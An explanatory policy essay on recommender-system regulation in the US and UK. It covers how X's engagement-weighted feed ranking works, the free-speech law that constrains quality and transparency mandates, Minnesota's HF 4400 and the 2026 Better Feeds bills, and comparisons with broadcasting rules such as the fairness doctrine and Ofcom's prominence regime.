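# Platform regulation for content quality and algorithmic transparency in the US and UK, and the free-speech objections to it

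## How feeds are ranked and what speech law protects

Social media companies build their feeds with recommender systems, software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed rules for this software. Some would make companies favour content that does well on a stated measure of quality, such as accuracy or public value. Others would make companies disclose how the software works. Both kinds of rule meet free-speech objections because algorithms largely determine who hears people when they speak online, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes at the start of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

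The strength of the free-speech objections depends partly on what a ranking system does and partly on what each country's law treats as a limit on speech.

### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to study because it published much of its code in 2023 and has released newer versions since. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the 2023 system as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. Engagement means what users do with content, such as watching, liking, replying and sharing. X is therefore a fair guide to the structure of other feeds, though the numbers below are specific to X.

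When a user opens X's For You feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the version X released in 2025 and report that it gathers about 1,700 posts, from both accounts the user follows and strangers. To find the strangers' posts, the 2026 version converts the user's history and each available post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts that match best, according to the notes to X's code (X, 2026).

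A model then predicts how the user will react to each candidate. X's notes list fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of a later release, counts about sixty. The model learns mostly from the user's own past engagement. None of the reactions on X's list measures accuracy or any other kind of merit.

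The software next combines the predictions into one score. It multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and the software is comparing two posts for one user.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
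|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 8% | 3% | 0.08 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.38 |

Post B leads, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like post A. The order flips if the company cuts the reply weight below 4.8, even though the posts and the user stay the same. At a weight of 4, post A scores 0.22 and post B scores 0.20. Li and Gao (2026) draw the same distinction in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, treating the prediction of reactions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. A legislator who wanted feeds to favour something other than engagement would probably start with the weights.

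In August 2026, X published weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, a ratio of ten to one. In 2023 the reply weight was 13.5, or 27 times that of a like. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary by a user named Mick on one of the latest releases, a like now has a weight of 0.708, and X has changed the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click four times since August, from -43.2 to -55.72. A statute that specified such a weight would be out of date within weeks.

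Weights can be negative, and the negative ones are large. In the walk-through, a predicted report has a weight of -234, which is 468 times the size of the weight for a like. On the example's scale, a 1 in 2,000 chance that the user would report post B would lower its score by 0.234 to about 0.15, putting post A ahead. The weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will react, and the formula doesn't count past reactions, so some users are wrong to read the figure as "one report cancels 468 likes".

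X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of repeat posts by one author, so a second post keeps 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%. Some filters run before scoring and remove duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has muted. Others run afterwards and remove deleted posts, spam and gore. In the release the walk-through describes, the software selects the 50 highest-scoring posts and shows 35, keeping 15 to replace any that the later filters remove. Finally, X inserts advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. It may also move ranked posts so that advertisements appear only next to compatible content, so the order on the screen can differ from the order of the scores.

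### Removing, demoting and recommending

Removing a post, demoting it and declining to recommend it are separate acts, though people often treat them as one when they talk about platform "censorship". A company that removes a post makes it unavailable to everyone. Demoting a post leaves it up but lowers its score, so fewer people see it. Declining to recommend a post means not showing it to people who don't follow its author.

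X runs ranking and visibility as separate systems. The visibility system shows each post, puts a warning screen over it, or drops it from the feed. It skips 26 checks when the viewer follows the author, so the same post can reach the author's followers but be dropped from strangers' feeds. This makes sense because a spam detector tuned to catch nearly everything will also catch innocent posts, and that mistake does less harm when the user never asked for the post.

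One drawback of demotion is that the author may never learn of it. Narayanan complained in his 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that platforms were increasingly downranking borderline posts silently instead of taking them down. Platforms handle so many posts that they will make mistakes whether they demote posts or remove them. In *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Withrow and Weissmann point out that a platform with 350 million uploads a day and 99.9% accuracy would still make hundreds of thousands of errors daily. They conclude that human reviewers remain essential. These errors are also a reason to tell authors when a company has demoted their posts, though that would help spammers too.

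Users have some influence over their feeds through whom they follow and mute and which posts they mark "not interested". The company holds nearly everything else, including each user's engagement history, the trained models, the labels that mark a post as spam, and the switches that turn whole components on and off. In X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights all set to zero, because X kept the working values elsewhere. X published its weights in August 2026, which supplied much of the missing information. Bekavac and Mayer also found filters that act on labels such as "spam" from Grok, X's language model, but no definition of what qualifies a post for the label.

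Commercial choices also affect ranking. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by paying "Blue" subscribers by four for their followers and by two for other viewers. Those boosts no longer run, but paid status is still an input to the prediction model. Bekavac and Mayer could not measure its effect from the code. Narayanan warned at the time that doubling a post's score would not necessarily double its audience, because reach depends on how users respond at each step.

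### What American law protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government, not private companies. X can demote a post for almost any reason without breaching it, but a state that orders X to demote the same post may well breach it. Users can invoke the right as speakers and as readers. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, companies can also invoke it, at least for some of their choices about which posts to carry.

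How strictly a court reviews a law that regulates speech depends mostly on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message, and it faces strict scrutiny. Courts presume it unconstitutional, and the government must prove that it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. A content-neutral law applies regardless of topic or message, and it faces intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but the law need not be the least restrictive option.

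A statute that required X to raise the score of accurate health posts would depend on what the posts say, so it would almost certainly be content-based. A statute that capped the weight of replies would apply to posts on any subject, and a state would defend it as content-neutral. X would answer that choosing the weights is expression and that the state is interfering with it.

A law's definitions can determine which First Amendment test a court applies. Virginia limited the time minors could spend on social media without a parent's consent, but exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping. A trial court held that the exemptions sorted speech by subject, and applied strict scrutiny. Florida's law defined covered platforms by their features, and in 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated that definition as content-neutral. The Congressional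 Research Service calls the case law here unclear, but a quality law that exempted news sites because they carry better material would draw the kind of distinction that defeated Virginia's law.

Some speech gets little or no protection, including obscenity, defamation and fraud, but most of what people mean by low-quality content is none of these. A crude, misleading or enraging post about immigration is ordinarily protected, and its poor quality gives a legislature no extra power to regulate it. Laws that force a company to speak also usually face strict scrutiny, but courts apply a more lenient standard, the Zauderer test, to purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures.

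Section 230 is a separate barrier, a statute that Congress could amend. Since 1996 it has prevented courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and has protected services that remove material in good faith. It has exceptions, notably for federal crimes and intellectual property. It also overrides conflicting state law, so a state law that lets people sue over harmful posts must comply with both Section 230 and the Constitution. Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers a company's own recommendations. The Third Circuit held in 2024 that it did not protect TikTok's, while the Second and Fourth Circuits have sided with Facebook in similar disputes.

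### What British law protects

British courts start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 made enforceable in the UK. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, including ideas that offend or shock. It also expressly allows governments to limit that freedom, provided the limit passes a three-part test.

Suppose Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, required a platform to keep posts that encourage self-harm out of children's feeds. Under Article 10, this limit must be prescribed by law, meaning that it rests on published rules clear enough for people to foresee how they apply. It must pursue a legitimate aim listed in the article, such as public safety, the prevention of crime, or the protection of health, morals or the rights of others. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, which courts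 take to mean that it responds proportionately to a pressing social need. To assess proportionality, UK judges consider whether the aim is important enough to justify the limit, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the result strikes a fair balance.

The British test resembles strict scrutiny, but British courts do not presume a content-based law invalid, as American courts do. Article 10 already lists the protection of health as a legitimate aim for restricting speech, while an American government would have to prove that interest compelling. British judges also tend to give Parliament and expert regulators some room in deciding how to strike the balance.

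The main British statute is the Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023. Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects full implementation by mid-2027. The Act covers search engines and services where users post content, if they have links with the UK. These services must assess and reduce the risk that people use them for crime, and take down illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also keep children away from some material that adults may lawfully post and read, such as content promoting eating disorders. The illegal-content duties have applied since March 2025, and the age-check duties since July 2025.

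Parliament left much of the detail to Ofcom. The official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023* describe duties of care, which Ofcom must issue codes of practice for, and other duties, including transparency reporting. A company that follows a code counts as having met the relevant duty, but it can use other measures if it is able to justify them. The reporting duty applies to categorised services, which Ofcom lists on a register. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *UK Online Safety Act*, and can ask a court to block access to a service. Ofcom is a public body, so it must comply with Article 10 whenever it uses these powers.

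### Before the law takes effect, or after

In the United States, trade groups tend to sue as soon as a state passes a law and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case proceeds. They must show that they will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that no later judgment could repair. Courts count even a brief loss of speech rights as such harm. A federal judge blocked Florida's 2021 law on content moderation the day before it was due to take effect. Challengers can also contest a whole law if a substantial number of its applications would be unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. This became harder in 2024, when the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider a law's full range of applications first. In 2025, two appeals courts rejected early challenges to state laws, in whole or in part.

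British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can at most declare it incompatible with the Convention, which leaves it in force until Parliament changes it. Litigation therefore focuses on regulations, codes and individual decisions, and on whether ministers or Ofcom have proportionately applied the limits Parliament chose. In August 2025 the High Court dismissed a challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to the regulations that determine which services are categorised. The judge added that the ruling did not authorise rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia, and that the government and Ofcom would have to justify any such rules as proportionate under Article 10.

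## Laws that would make feeds favour quality

A content quality standard is a rule that a recommender system must favour content judged good by some stated measure. A legislature has to choose that measure before a court can decide whether the rule goes too far. Engagement is a poor measure because people often reply to posts they hate, so lawmakers and researchers have looked at four others.

Considered ratings are the answers users give when a platform asks them about a post, for example whether it was worth their time. Agreement across groups also starts from users' reactions, but favours posts that get good ratings from people who usually disagree with each other. Researchers call this bridging, and several platforms use it for Community Notes, where users write context for other people's posts and software picks which notes to display. Source ratings score the publisher, so every article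 from one news site starts with the same score. Long-term value to the user is based on what people want on reflection. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines it as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations".

These measures can rate the same post differently. An accurate but furious newspaper article about abortion might do well on source ratings and badly on agreement, while its considered ratings would depend on who answered. Funny clips watched at 1 a.m. might each get good ratings and still leave the user regretting staying up.

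The measures also differ in who judges quality. Source ratings leave this to an outside company or, if a statute names the approved list, to the state. The statutory version would probably be the hardest to defend in an American court, because the state would be choosing between speakers. The Minnesota bills below rely on users' judgments instead.

### Minnesota's 2024 mandate

Representatives Stephenson and Bahner introduced HF 4400 in the Minnesota House in February 2024. Hopkins (2024), in *Bill Summary*, a nonpartisan analysis for the House, traces most of the bill to recommendations in the state attorney general's report on technology and young people's well-being. The quality mandate is in the bill's first engrossment, the text as amended in committee (Minnesota Legislature, *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, 2024). The bill would have applied to social media platforms that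 did business in Minnesota and had more than 10,000 monthly active users.

The section on ranking had three clauses. Clause (a) required platforms to let users mark any post as high or low quality, and say whether it fitted their preferences, in two clicks or fewer. Clause (b) required the ranking system to "optimize" content that "a varied set of account holders indicates is of high quality" and that complied with the user's expressed preferences. Clause (c) barred the system from optimizing content unrelated to those preferences to maximize engagement.

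Expressed preferences had to be "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous", and a platform could not infer them from time spent, comments or reshares. X's formula consists largely of predictions about such behaviour, so X would have needed new inputs.

Moehring and colleagues report that only a fraction of users use the controls, so most users on most platforms never state a preference. Clause (c) would arguably have stopped a platform from ranking these users' feeds by engagement, because the ranking would not relate to a stated preference. HF 4400 did not specify what the platform should use instead.

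The rest of the bill limited how much any account could message, comment or post each day, made accounts private by default, let users opt out of features such as autoplay, and required platforms to publish how their ranking worked.

### Averaging or agreement

Clause (b) does not specify how a platform should combine many ratings into one judgment. The table gives hypothetical ratings of posts A and B from the ranking example by two equally large groups of users who usually disagree. Each figure is the share of a group that called the post high quality.

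| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 55% |
| Post B | 95% | 25% | 60% | 25% |

Averaging puts post B first, with 60 to post A's 57.5. A rule that requires support from both groups puts post A first, because a majority of each group approves of it and three quarters of group 2 do not approve of post B. Since the users, posts and ratings are the same in both cases, whoever picks the formula is making a choice about speech, because they decide whether the post that one side loves or the post that both sides tolerate reaches more people.

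The average also depends on who rates the posts. Post B leads as long as group 1 supplies more than 46% of the ratings. If group 1's members are slightly less likely to rate, post A leads under both formulas.

Ranking by agreement can also fail if the platform draws the groups badly. HF 4400 defined a "varied set of account holders" as people with "different behaviors and histories", which describes almost any two people. Suppose a platform divided the same users by the month they joined, and each half happened to contain equal numbers from groups 1 and 2. Both halves would then give post A 57.5% and post B 60%, so post B would win even under a rule that required support from both halves. A bridging formula works only if the groups separate people who disagree. Community Notes infers from contributors' past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. HF 4400 let each platform choose its method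 and required it to publish an explanation, including which behaviours it used as signals.

### What was left when the law passed

Minnesota's quality mandate, HF 4400, failed in 2024. As introduced, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) let anyone injured by a violation sue and set civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The first engrossment removed both provisions and left enforcement to the attorney general. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the bill as dead after its second reading on 18 March.

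The bigger cut came in the Senate, to the companion bill, SF 4696. On 9 April its sponsor, Senator Judy Seeberger, offered an amendment that replaced the whole text. The version published by the Minnesota Senate (2024) keeps the duties to disclose but has no duty to optimize for quality, ban on maximizing engagement, account limits or privacy defaults. According to the Minnesota Senate's *Minutes* (2024), the committee accepted the amendment on a voice vote. Two industry groups and the attorney general's office testified on the bill at the same meeting. The industry's constitutional objections probably contributed to the cuts, though the minutes record no reasons for them.

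The disclosure duties became law that year. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires a platform to explain how it assesses the quality of content and how much weight that assessment has in ranking, but does not require it to favour quality. The statute still defines "expressed preferences" but omits the definition of "varied set of account holders", which nothing in the law depends on any more.

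### Long-term value and the 2026 bills

The next attempt came from *Better Feeds*, which makes a different complaint about engagement. Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms are wrong to treat impulsive clicks as evidence of what users want. They borrow the example of a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest had been trying to eat less.

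Some reformers would have platforms rely on preferences that users express deliberately. Platforms would look first to settings and controls, where people use them, then to the accounts a user chooses to follow and to surveys of a small sample of users, whose answers a model can extend to everyone else. These reformers are also wary of the usual alternative, the chronological feed, because it rewards people who post constantly.

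For the United States, they recommend that platforms give adults the option of a feed built for long-term value and make it the default only for minors. A platform that knows too little about what minors value would have to give them a non-personalised feed. For countries with fewer constitutional limits, they recommend making the long-term feed the default for everyone.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) goes further than that American advice. It makes long-term value the default for all users, including adults, adds a separate default for minors, and drops the non-personalised fallback. Minnesota legislators introduced it almost clause for clause in March 2026, as HF 3980 in the House and SF 4380 in the Senate. Bahner, a co-sponsor of HF 4400, was among the House sponsors.

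The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) requires that any platform recommender system using personal data maximize "one or more long-term user value metrics" by default. Platforms must base these metrics on what users have told them or on predictions from survey answers, not on clicks, likes or watching time. Platforms can therefore cover users who give no feedback by surveying some people and predicting for the rest.

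The weak point is that the bill requires only "one or more" metrics, which it defines as whichever ones the platform uses to measure long-term value. A company could choose a single survey question, such as whether users want more posts like this one, and maximize that, which might produce a feed much like its current one. A company acting in good faith could do much better, but the default alone doesn't require it to.

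The bill also arguably excludes too much. Jonathan Stray, a member of the *Better Feeds* working group, points out in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement helps platforms keep users over the long run. Someone who keeps coming back to a platform for months or years is probably getting some value from it. The working group recommends that companies track, among other things, the share of people still using the platform after a year. SF 4380 would seem to bar a company from using that figure as evidence of value.

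### How a holdout works

Platforms choose their own metrics under SF 4380, so the bill's main check on them is a holdout test. The company must test every change to the design of its recommender system for at least 12 months against a holdout group, a set of users whose feed stays as it was while everyone else's changes. Each year it must publish its long-term value metrics and the results for the holdout group and for everyone else, and pay an independent auditor to check them.

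Suppose that after a year, 55% of the holdout group call their time on the platform worthwhile, against 52% of other users, who spend more minutes a day there. The year's changes have raised engagement but lowered value, and the company has to publish the value figures. An ordinary two-week experiment could easily have missed this, because satisfaction changes much more slowly than time spent. Moehring and colleagues think the prospect of publication would push companies to build feeds that perform well after a year.

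The comparison covers all of the year's changes together. The paper presents this as an advantage, since companies can keep individual changes secret. But outsiders cannot tell which change did the damage, and a good change can hide the harm from a bad one.

A company could also rig the comparison by neglecting the holdout group's feed. If it stops retraining the models that serve those users, their feed gets worse and the new feed looks better by comparison. This is why the bill requires companies to give the auditor full access. The auditor has to check both the arithmetic and whether the company maintained the old feed.

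Small services would struggle because, by the usual statistical standards, a company needs roughly 39,000 answers from each group to detect a one-point difference in a yes-or-no survey. HF 4400 exempted platforms with 10,000 monthly users or fewer, but SF 4380 has no minimum size and covers any website or app that uses personal data to recommend things. A small online shop with a "you may also like" panel would need a year-long holdout and an annual audit. This looks like a drafting mistake, which legislators could fix by adding a minimum size.

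### What happened to the bills

Neither Minnesota bill got out of its first committee. track.mn's *HF3980* lists no action on the House bill after its referral on 5 March 2026, and the Minnesota Legislature's last entry for the Senate bill is the addition of an author on 17 March. The session ended on 18 May. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills in the next legislature, which convenes on 12 January 2027.

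Minnesota passed a law, HF 4138, that requires parental consent for under-16s and bans infinite scroll and autoplay on children's accounts (Griffith, 2026, *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for Minnesota children*).

Illinois followed a similar path. Senator Sue Rezin filed the full model on 5 February 2026 as the Better Social Media Feeds Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3454* (2026) has the same long-term default for all users. In June both chambers passed a different bill, by 57 to 0 and 113 to 0, which covers only children. NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026) reports that phones and computers would send a user's age to platforms, which would adjust features such as algorithmic feeds.

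Alabama Representative Ben Robbins introduced HB 171, which borrows the model's provisions on disclosure and user controls. It would require platforms to honour what users ask to see or block, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) notes that it lacks the long-term default and the holdouts.

Legislators in both Minnesota and Illinois passed rules for children but not the general quality default. Part of the reason must be political, since protecting children is an easier vote. Legal risk was probably another reason, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute itself warns that courts may not uphold statutes based on its model.

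### The objections

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) told Minnesota legislators that HF 4400 gave platforms no workable guidance, because "quality" is subjective and "varied set" had no clear meaning. Vagueness in a speech law is also a constitutional problem, since people who can't tell what the law forbids will avoid some lawful speech too.

One answer is that the state never had to define quality, because users would. This works fairly well for "high quality", since a platform can count button presses, but it doesn't clarify "optimize", which the bill defined as "promoted, prioritized, or maximized", three very different demands.

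In the ranking example, post A had an engagement score of 0.25 and post B had 0.38. Suppose the platform adds a quality term, which is a weight multiplied by the lower of the two groups' ratings. At a weight of 0.3, post B still leads by 0.455 to 0.415. At 0.6, post A leads by 0.58 to 0.53. Post A overtakes post B at a weight of about 0.43. The platform has "promoted" post A at both 0.3 and 0.6, and HF 4400 gave no way to tell which weight would have satisfied the attorney general.

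In its letter, CCIA worried that users would sue whenever they saw a post they thought was poor. The first engrossment addressed this by removing private lawsuits. SF 4380 brought them back, with damages of at least $5,000 per user per violation. For a platform with 100,000 users in Minnesota, one violation that affected all of them could cost $500 million. The duty to take "all reasonable steps" to follow users' preferences is a weak basis for damages that large. Leaving enforcement to the attorney general, as in HF 4400, seems better.

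TechNet, an association of technology executives, predicted in testimony filed alongside CCIA's that platforms would "overly censor" to avoid liability. This seems only partly right, because HF 4400 attached no penalty to hosting a post. A company worried about liability would have had little reason to delete posts, but it might well have demoted too many.

**Minority speech.** *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, argues that a "varied set" of users might rate posts by marginalised communities as low quality.

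Ranking posts by average approval can favour those that mock a minority. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of users. If 90% of them and 30% of everyone else approve of a post about their lives, its average approval is 36%. If 5% of them and 70% of everyone else approve of a post mocking them, its average is 63.5%, so the mocking post ranks higher. If posts are instead ranked by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, the minority's own post wins, by 30% to 5%. Requiring agreement in this way gives the minority a veto over posts that the majority enjoys at its expense, but it also gives the majority a veto over the minority's posts. Both posts would rank below one that offends nobody.

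HF 4400 had a partial safeguard. Clause (b) specified what platforms were to favour, but the bill did not prohibit them from showing other posts that matched a user's stated preferences, so someone who asked for posts about their own community could still have seen them. The community would have found it harder to reach strangers, though, which matters a good deal to a group trying to change people's minds.

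People will try to rig any rating that affects reach. Hopkins explains that the account limits in HF 4400 were meant to address this, because a small number of very active accounts, often new "burner" accounts, can dominate discussion. The limits covered reacting to posts, which would probably have included rating their quality.

The drafting was poor, however. New accounts could do no more in a day than the median account. If over half of a platform's accounts post nothing on a typical day, the median is zero, and a new user could not post at all. Established accounts were limited to two standard deviations above the median. A few extremely active accounts inflate the standard deviation, so heavy spammers would have raised their own limit.

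Agreement across groups offers better protection. Say group 2 has 1,000 genuine raters, and 250 of them approve of post B. To raise that share to post A's 55%, a campaign would need about 670 fake accounts, all approving. Each would also need a history convincing enough for the software to place it in group 2. Fake approval in group 1 would not help, though it would under averaging.

The Disruptive Competition Project also warns that a standardised ranking system would make the internet "very bland" by stopping services from offering anything distinctive. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, testifying to the same committee as CCIA, similarly argued that HF 4400 would seem to ban platforms from offering anything a user had not expressly sought.

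Withrow reads clause (c) too broadly. It applied only when a platform promoted unrelated content in order to maximize engagement, so a platform could have recommended a surprising post for some other reason. But he is close to right about feeds like X's, which rank by predicted engagement and so recommend nearly everything for that reason. The complaint about standardisation is weaker. Each platform would have collected ratings from its own users and chosen its own formula, so a chess site and a gossip site would still have had different feeds.

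The agreement formula still favours bland posts. Post A wins because nobody minds it much. A feed ranked entirely by agreement would underrate satire, minority opinion and most good arguments about contested subjects. A platform could reduce this problem by using the formula only for posts about politics. A statute that required this would single out a subject and so face strict scrutiny.

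## Broadcasting standards and public-service content on video platforms

People who want rules for feeds often point out that governments have regulated the quality of radio and television for decades. Britain still does. The United States dropped its main rule in 1987, though its broadcasting regulator has recently used another rule, against distorted news, much more often.

### The British rules

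Television broadcasters in the UK generally need a licence, and licence holders must follow Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, which requires them to report news with due accuracy and due impartiality. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a report on vaccines need not give half its time to people who think vaccines are useless. Broadcasters must also be impartial about political controversies in other programmes.

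Ofcom acts after a programme goes out, often on a viewer's complaint. It can order a correction, impose a fine or revoke a licence. In 2019 it fined RT, a channel funded by the Russian state, £200,000 over seven programmes, some of them about the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. In 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected RT's argument that Ofcom had breached Article 10.

The BBC, ITV, STV, Channel 4, 5 and the Welsh-language S4C have extra duties, known as the public-service remit. Together they must provide programmes that inform, educate and entertain, and meet quotas, for example for original British programmes. In exchange they get the first five places on the television guide. Those places are worth less to them than they were, because fewer viewers turn to live television first. The share fell from 41% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, according to *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation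 paper from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport.

### The fairness doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American radio and television stations. From 1949 its fairness doctrine required them to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to give it to him free. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The justices reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so a licence holder had no right to keep everyone else off the air.

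Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers, striking down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to attacks in the press.

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, because any programme on a disputed issue could bring demands for free airtime. It abandoned the doctrine in 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into statute. Much of the FCC's evidence came from broadcasters who wanted the rule gone, but the incentive to avoid controversy is easy to see, and platforms would have it too. A platform required to give users balanced coverage of abortion could comply by demoting every post about it.

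Enforcement would also be harder because each user of a personalised feed sees different posts. A regulator can listen to a station's broadcasts, which are the same for everyone, but on a platform it would have to sort posts by viewpoint and then check millions of feeds.

### News distortion

The FCC also has a long-standing policy against news distortion, which means deliberately slanting or staging the news. The agency traditionally required evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a memo telling staff to falsify a story, and it rarely found a breach. The policy applies to licensed stations, so it doesn't cover cable channels or websites.

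In 2024 CBS broadcast two different parts of an answer Kamala Harris gave in an interview during her presidential campaign, and a conservative group filed a news distortion complaint with the FCC. The FCC dismissed the complaint in January 2025 and reopened it within a week, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr. CBS handed over its unedited footage, which the FCC published. That July the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. In September Carr raised news distortion again over a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back the following week. In November former FCC chairs and commissioners from both parties petitioned the agency to repeal its news distortion policy, but Carr refused.

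The FCC got these results without finding that either network had distorted anything. It could do so because it also approves mergers and renews licences. A vague duty to favour "quality" in feeds would carry the same risk wherever the official enforcing it has other power over the company.

### From airwaves to feeds

Supporters of broadcasting regulation argue that because frequencies are scarce, the state has to decide who may use them and can attach conditions to the licences it grants. They add that broadcasts reach almost everyone, and that the public needs accurate news and a range of views that the market may not supply. They conclude that the state may require broadcasters to serve the public interest.

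The scarcity argument for regulating broadcasters doesn't carry over to video platforms. DCMS itself says that technology is removing the old constraints, and that people upload over 20 million videos a day to YouTube. The US Supreme Court refused to treat the internet as a scarce medium in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Reformers can reply that attention is scarce, since a feed has room for only a few of the posts available. But a newspaper's front page also has limited room, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court still struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized.

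YouTube has no broadcasting licence to which a government could attach a duty. British broadcasters get good positions on the television guide in return for accepting obligations, while a platform that had to promote them would get nothing from the state. This difference matters less in Britain than in the United States, because British courts ask whether any limit on speech is proportionate. Still, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states license broadcasters and has no equivalent clause for video platforms.

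Reach, one of the reasons for regulating broadcasters, also applies well to video platforms. The BBC and YouTube each had 19% of the viewing that DCMS analysed in the third quarter of 2025. Among people aged 16 to 24, video-sharing platforms and streaming services took 74% of video time at home in 2024, against 9% for live television. YouTube's reach is spread across millions of videos, so one bad video usually does less damage than one bad news bulletin, but recommender systems can quickly close that gap. Ofcom found that algorithmic recommendations were pivotal in spreading divisive claims after the Southport stabbings in 2024, when riots broke out across the UK.

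The public interest in accurate news is at least as strong online as in broadcasting, but the evidence that public-service news serves that interest is weaker than DCMS implies. Ofcom found that people who use such news are better at identifying important facts and less polarised, but they may have been better informed before they chose the BBC. A rule promoting public-service news in feeds would mostly affect people who haven't chosen it.

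*Red Lion* relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, so American reformers can't use it to justify regulating feeds. British ministers can make their case without that argument, but they need better evidence on the last point.

### From television apps to YouTube

The Media Act 2024 extends Britain's prominence rules for public-service channels to their apps. Makers of major smart televisions, set-top boxes and streaming sticks will have to make apps such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX easy to find. The law firm CMS's *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media* notes that the Act will not be fully in force for some time. The rules also do not apply inside the YouTube app, as Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament.

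In *Transmission Critical*, its July 2025 review of public-service media, Ofcom urged broadcasters and YouTube to agree on prominence and fair commercial terms, and recommended that the government consider a law to back this up. The BBC did not respond to the idea of extending prominence rules, according to Broadcast's *Google platform quiet on potential legislation*, and had so far resisted putting full-length programmes on YouTube. In January 2026 it agreed to make programmes specifically for the platform.

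The government replied in June 2026 with the DCMS paper, which makes two proposals. The first is a law requiring social media companies, and possibly video platforms, to make trustworthy news prominent. The second is to make public-service programmes in general easier to find on video platforms, preferably through voluntary agreements, though ministers would consider legislating if those fall short.

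Most of the design was still undecided when the consultation closed on 31 August. DCMS had asked whether news prominence should be permanent or apply only during crises, and whether users should be able to turn it off. Letting users turn it off would make the rule much easier to defend as proportionate, though the people who most distrust the BBC would presumably be the first to do so. A crisis-only rule would interfere less, but someone would have to decide when there was a crisis, and a minister would be a poor choice for that role.

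YouTube is the most-watched service among children aged 4 to 15. The main public-service broadcasters' output of new British children's programmes fell from 673 hours in 2016 to 380 in 2024. The UK government announced in June that it would ban under-16s from social media, including YouTube, with exemptions for services such as YouTube Kids. Any rule requiring platforms to give public-service children's programmes prominence would therefore matter mainly on the exempt services.

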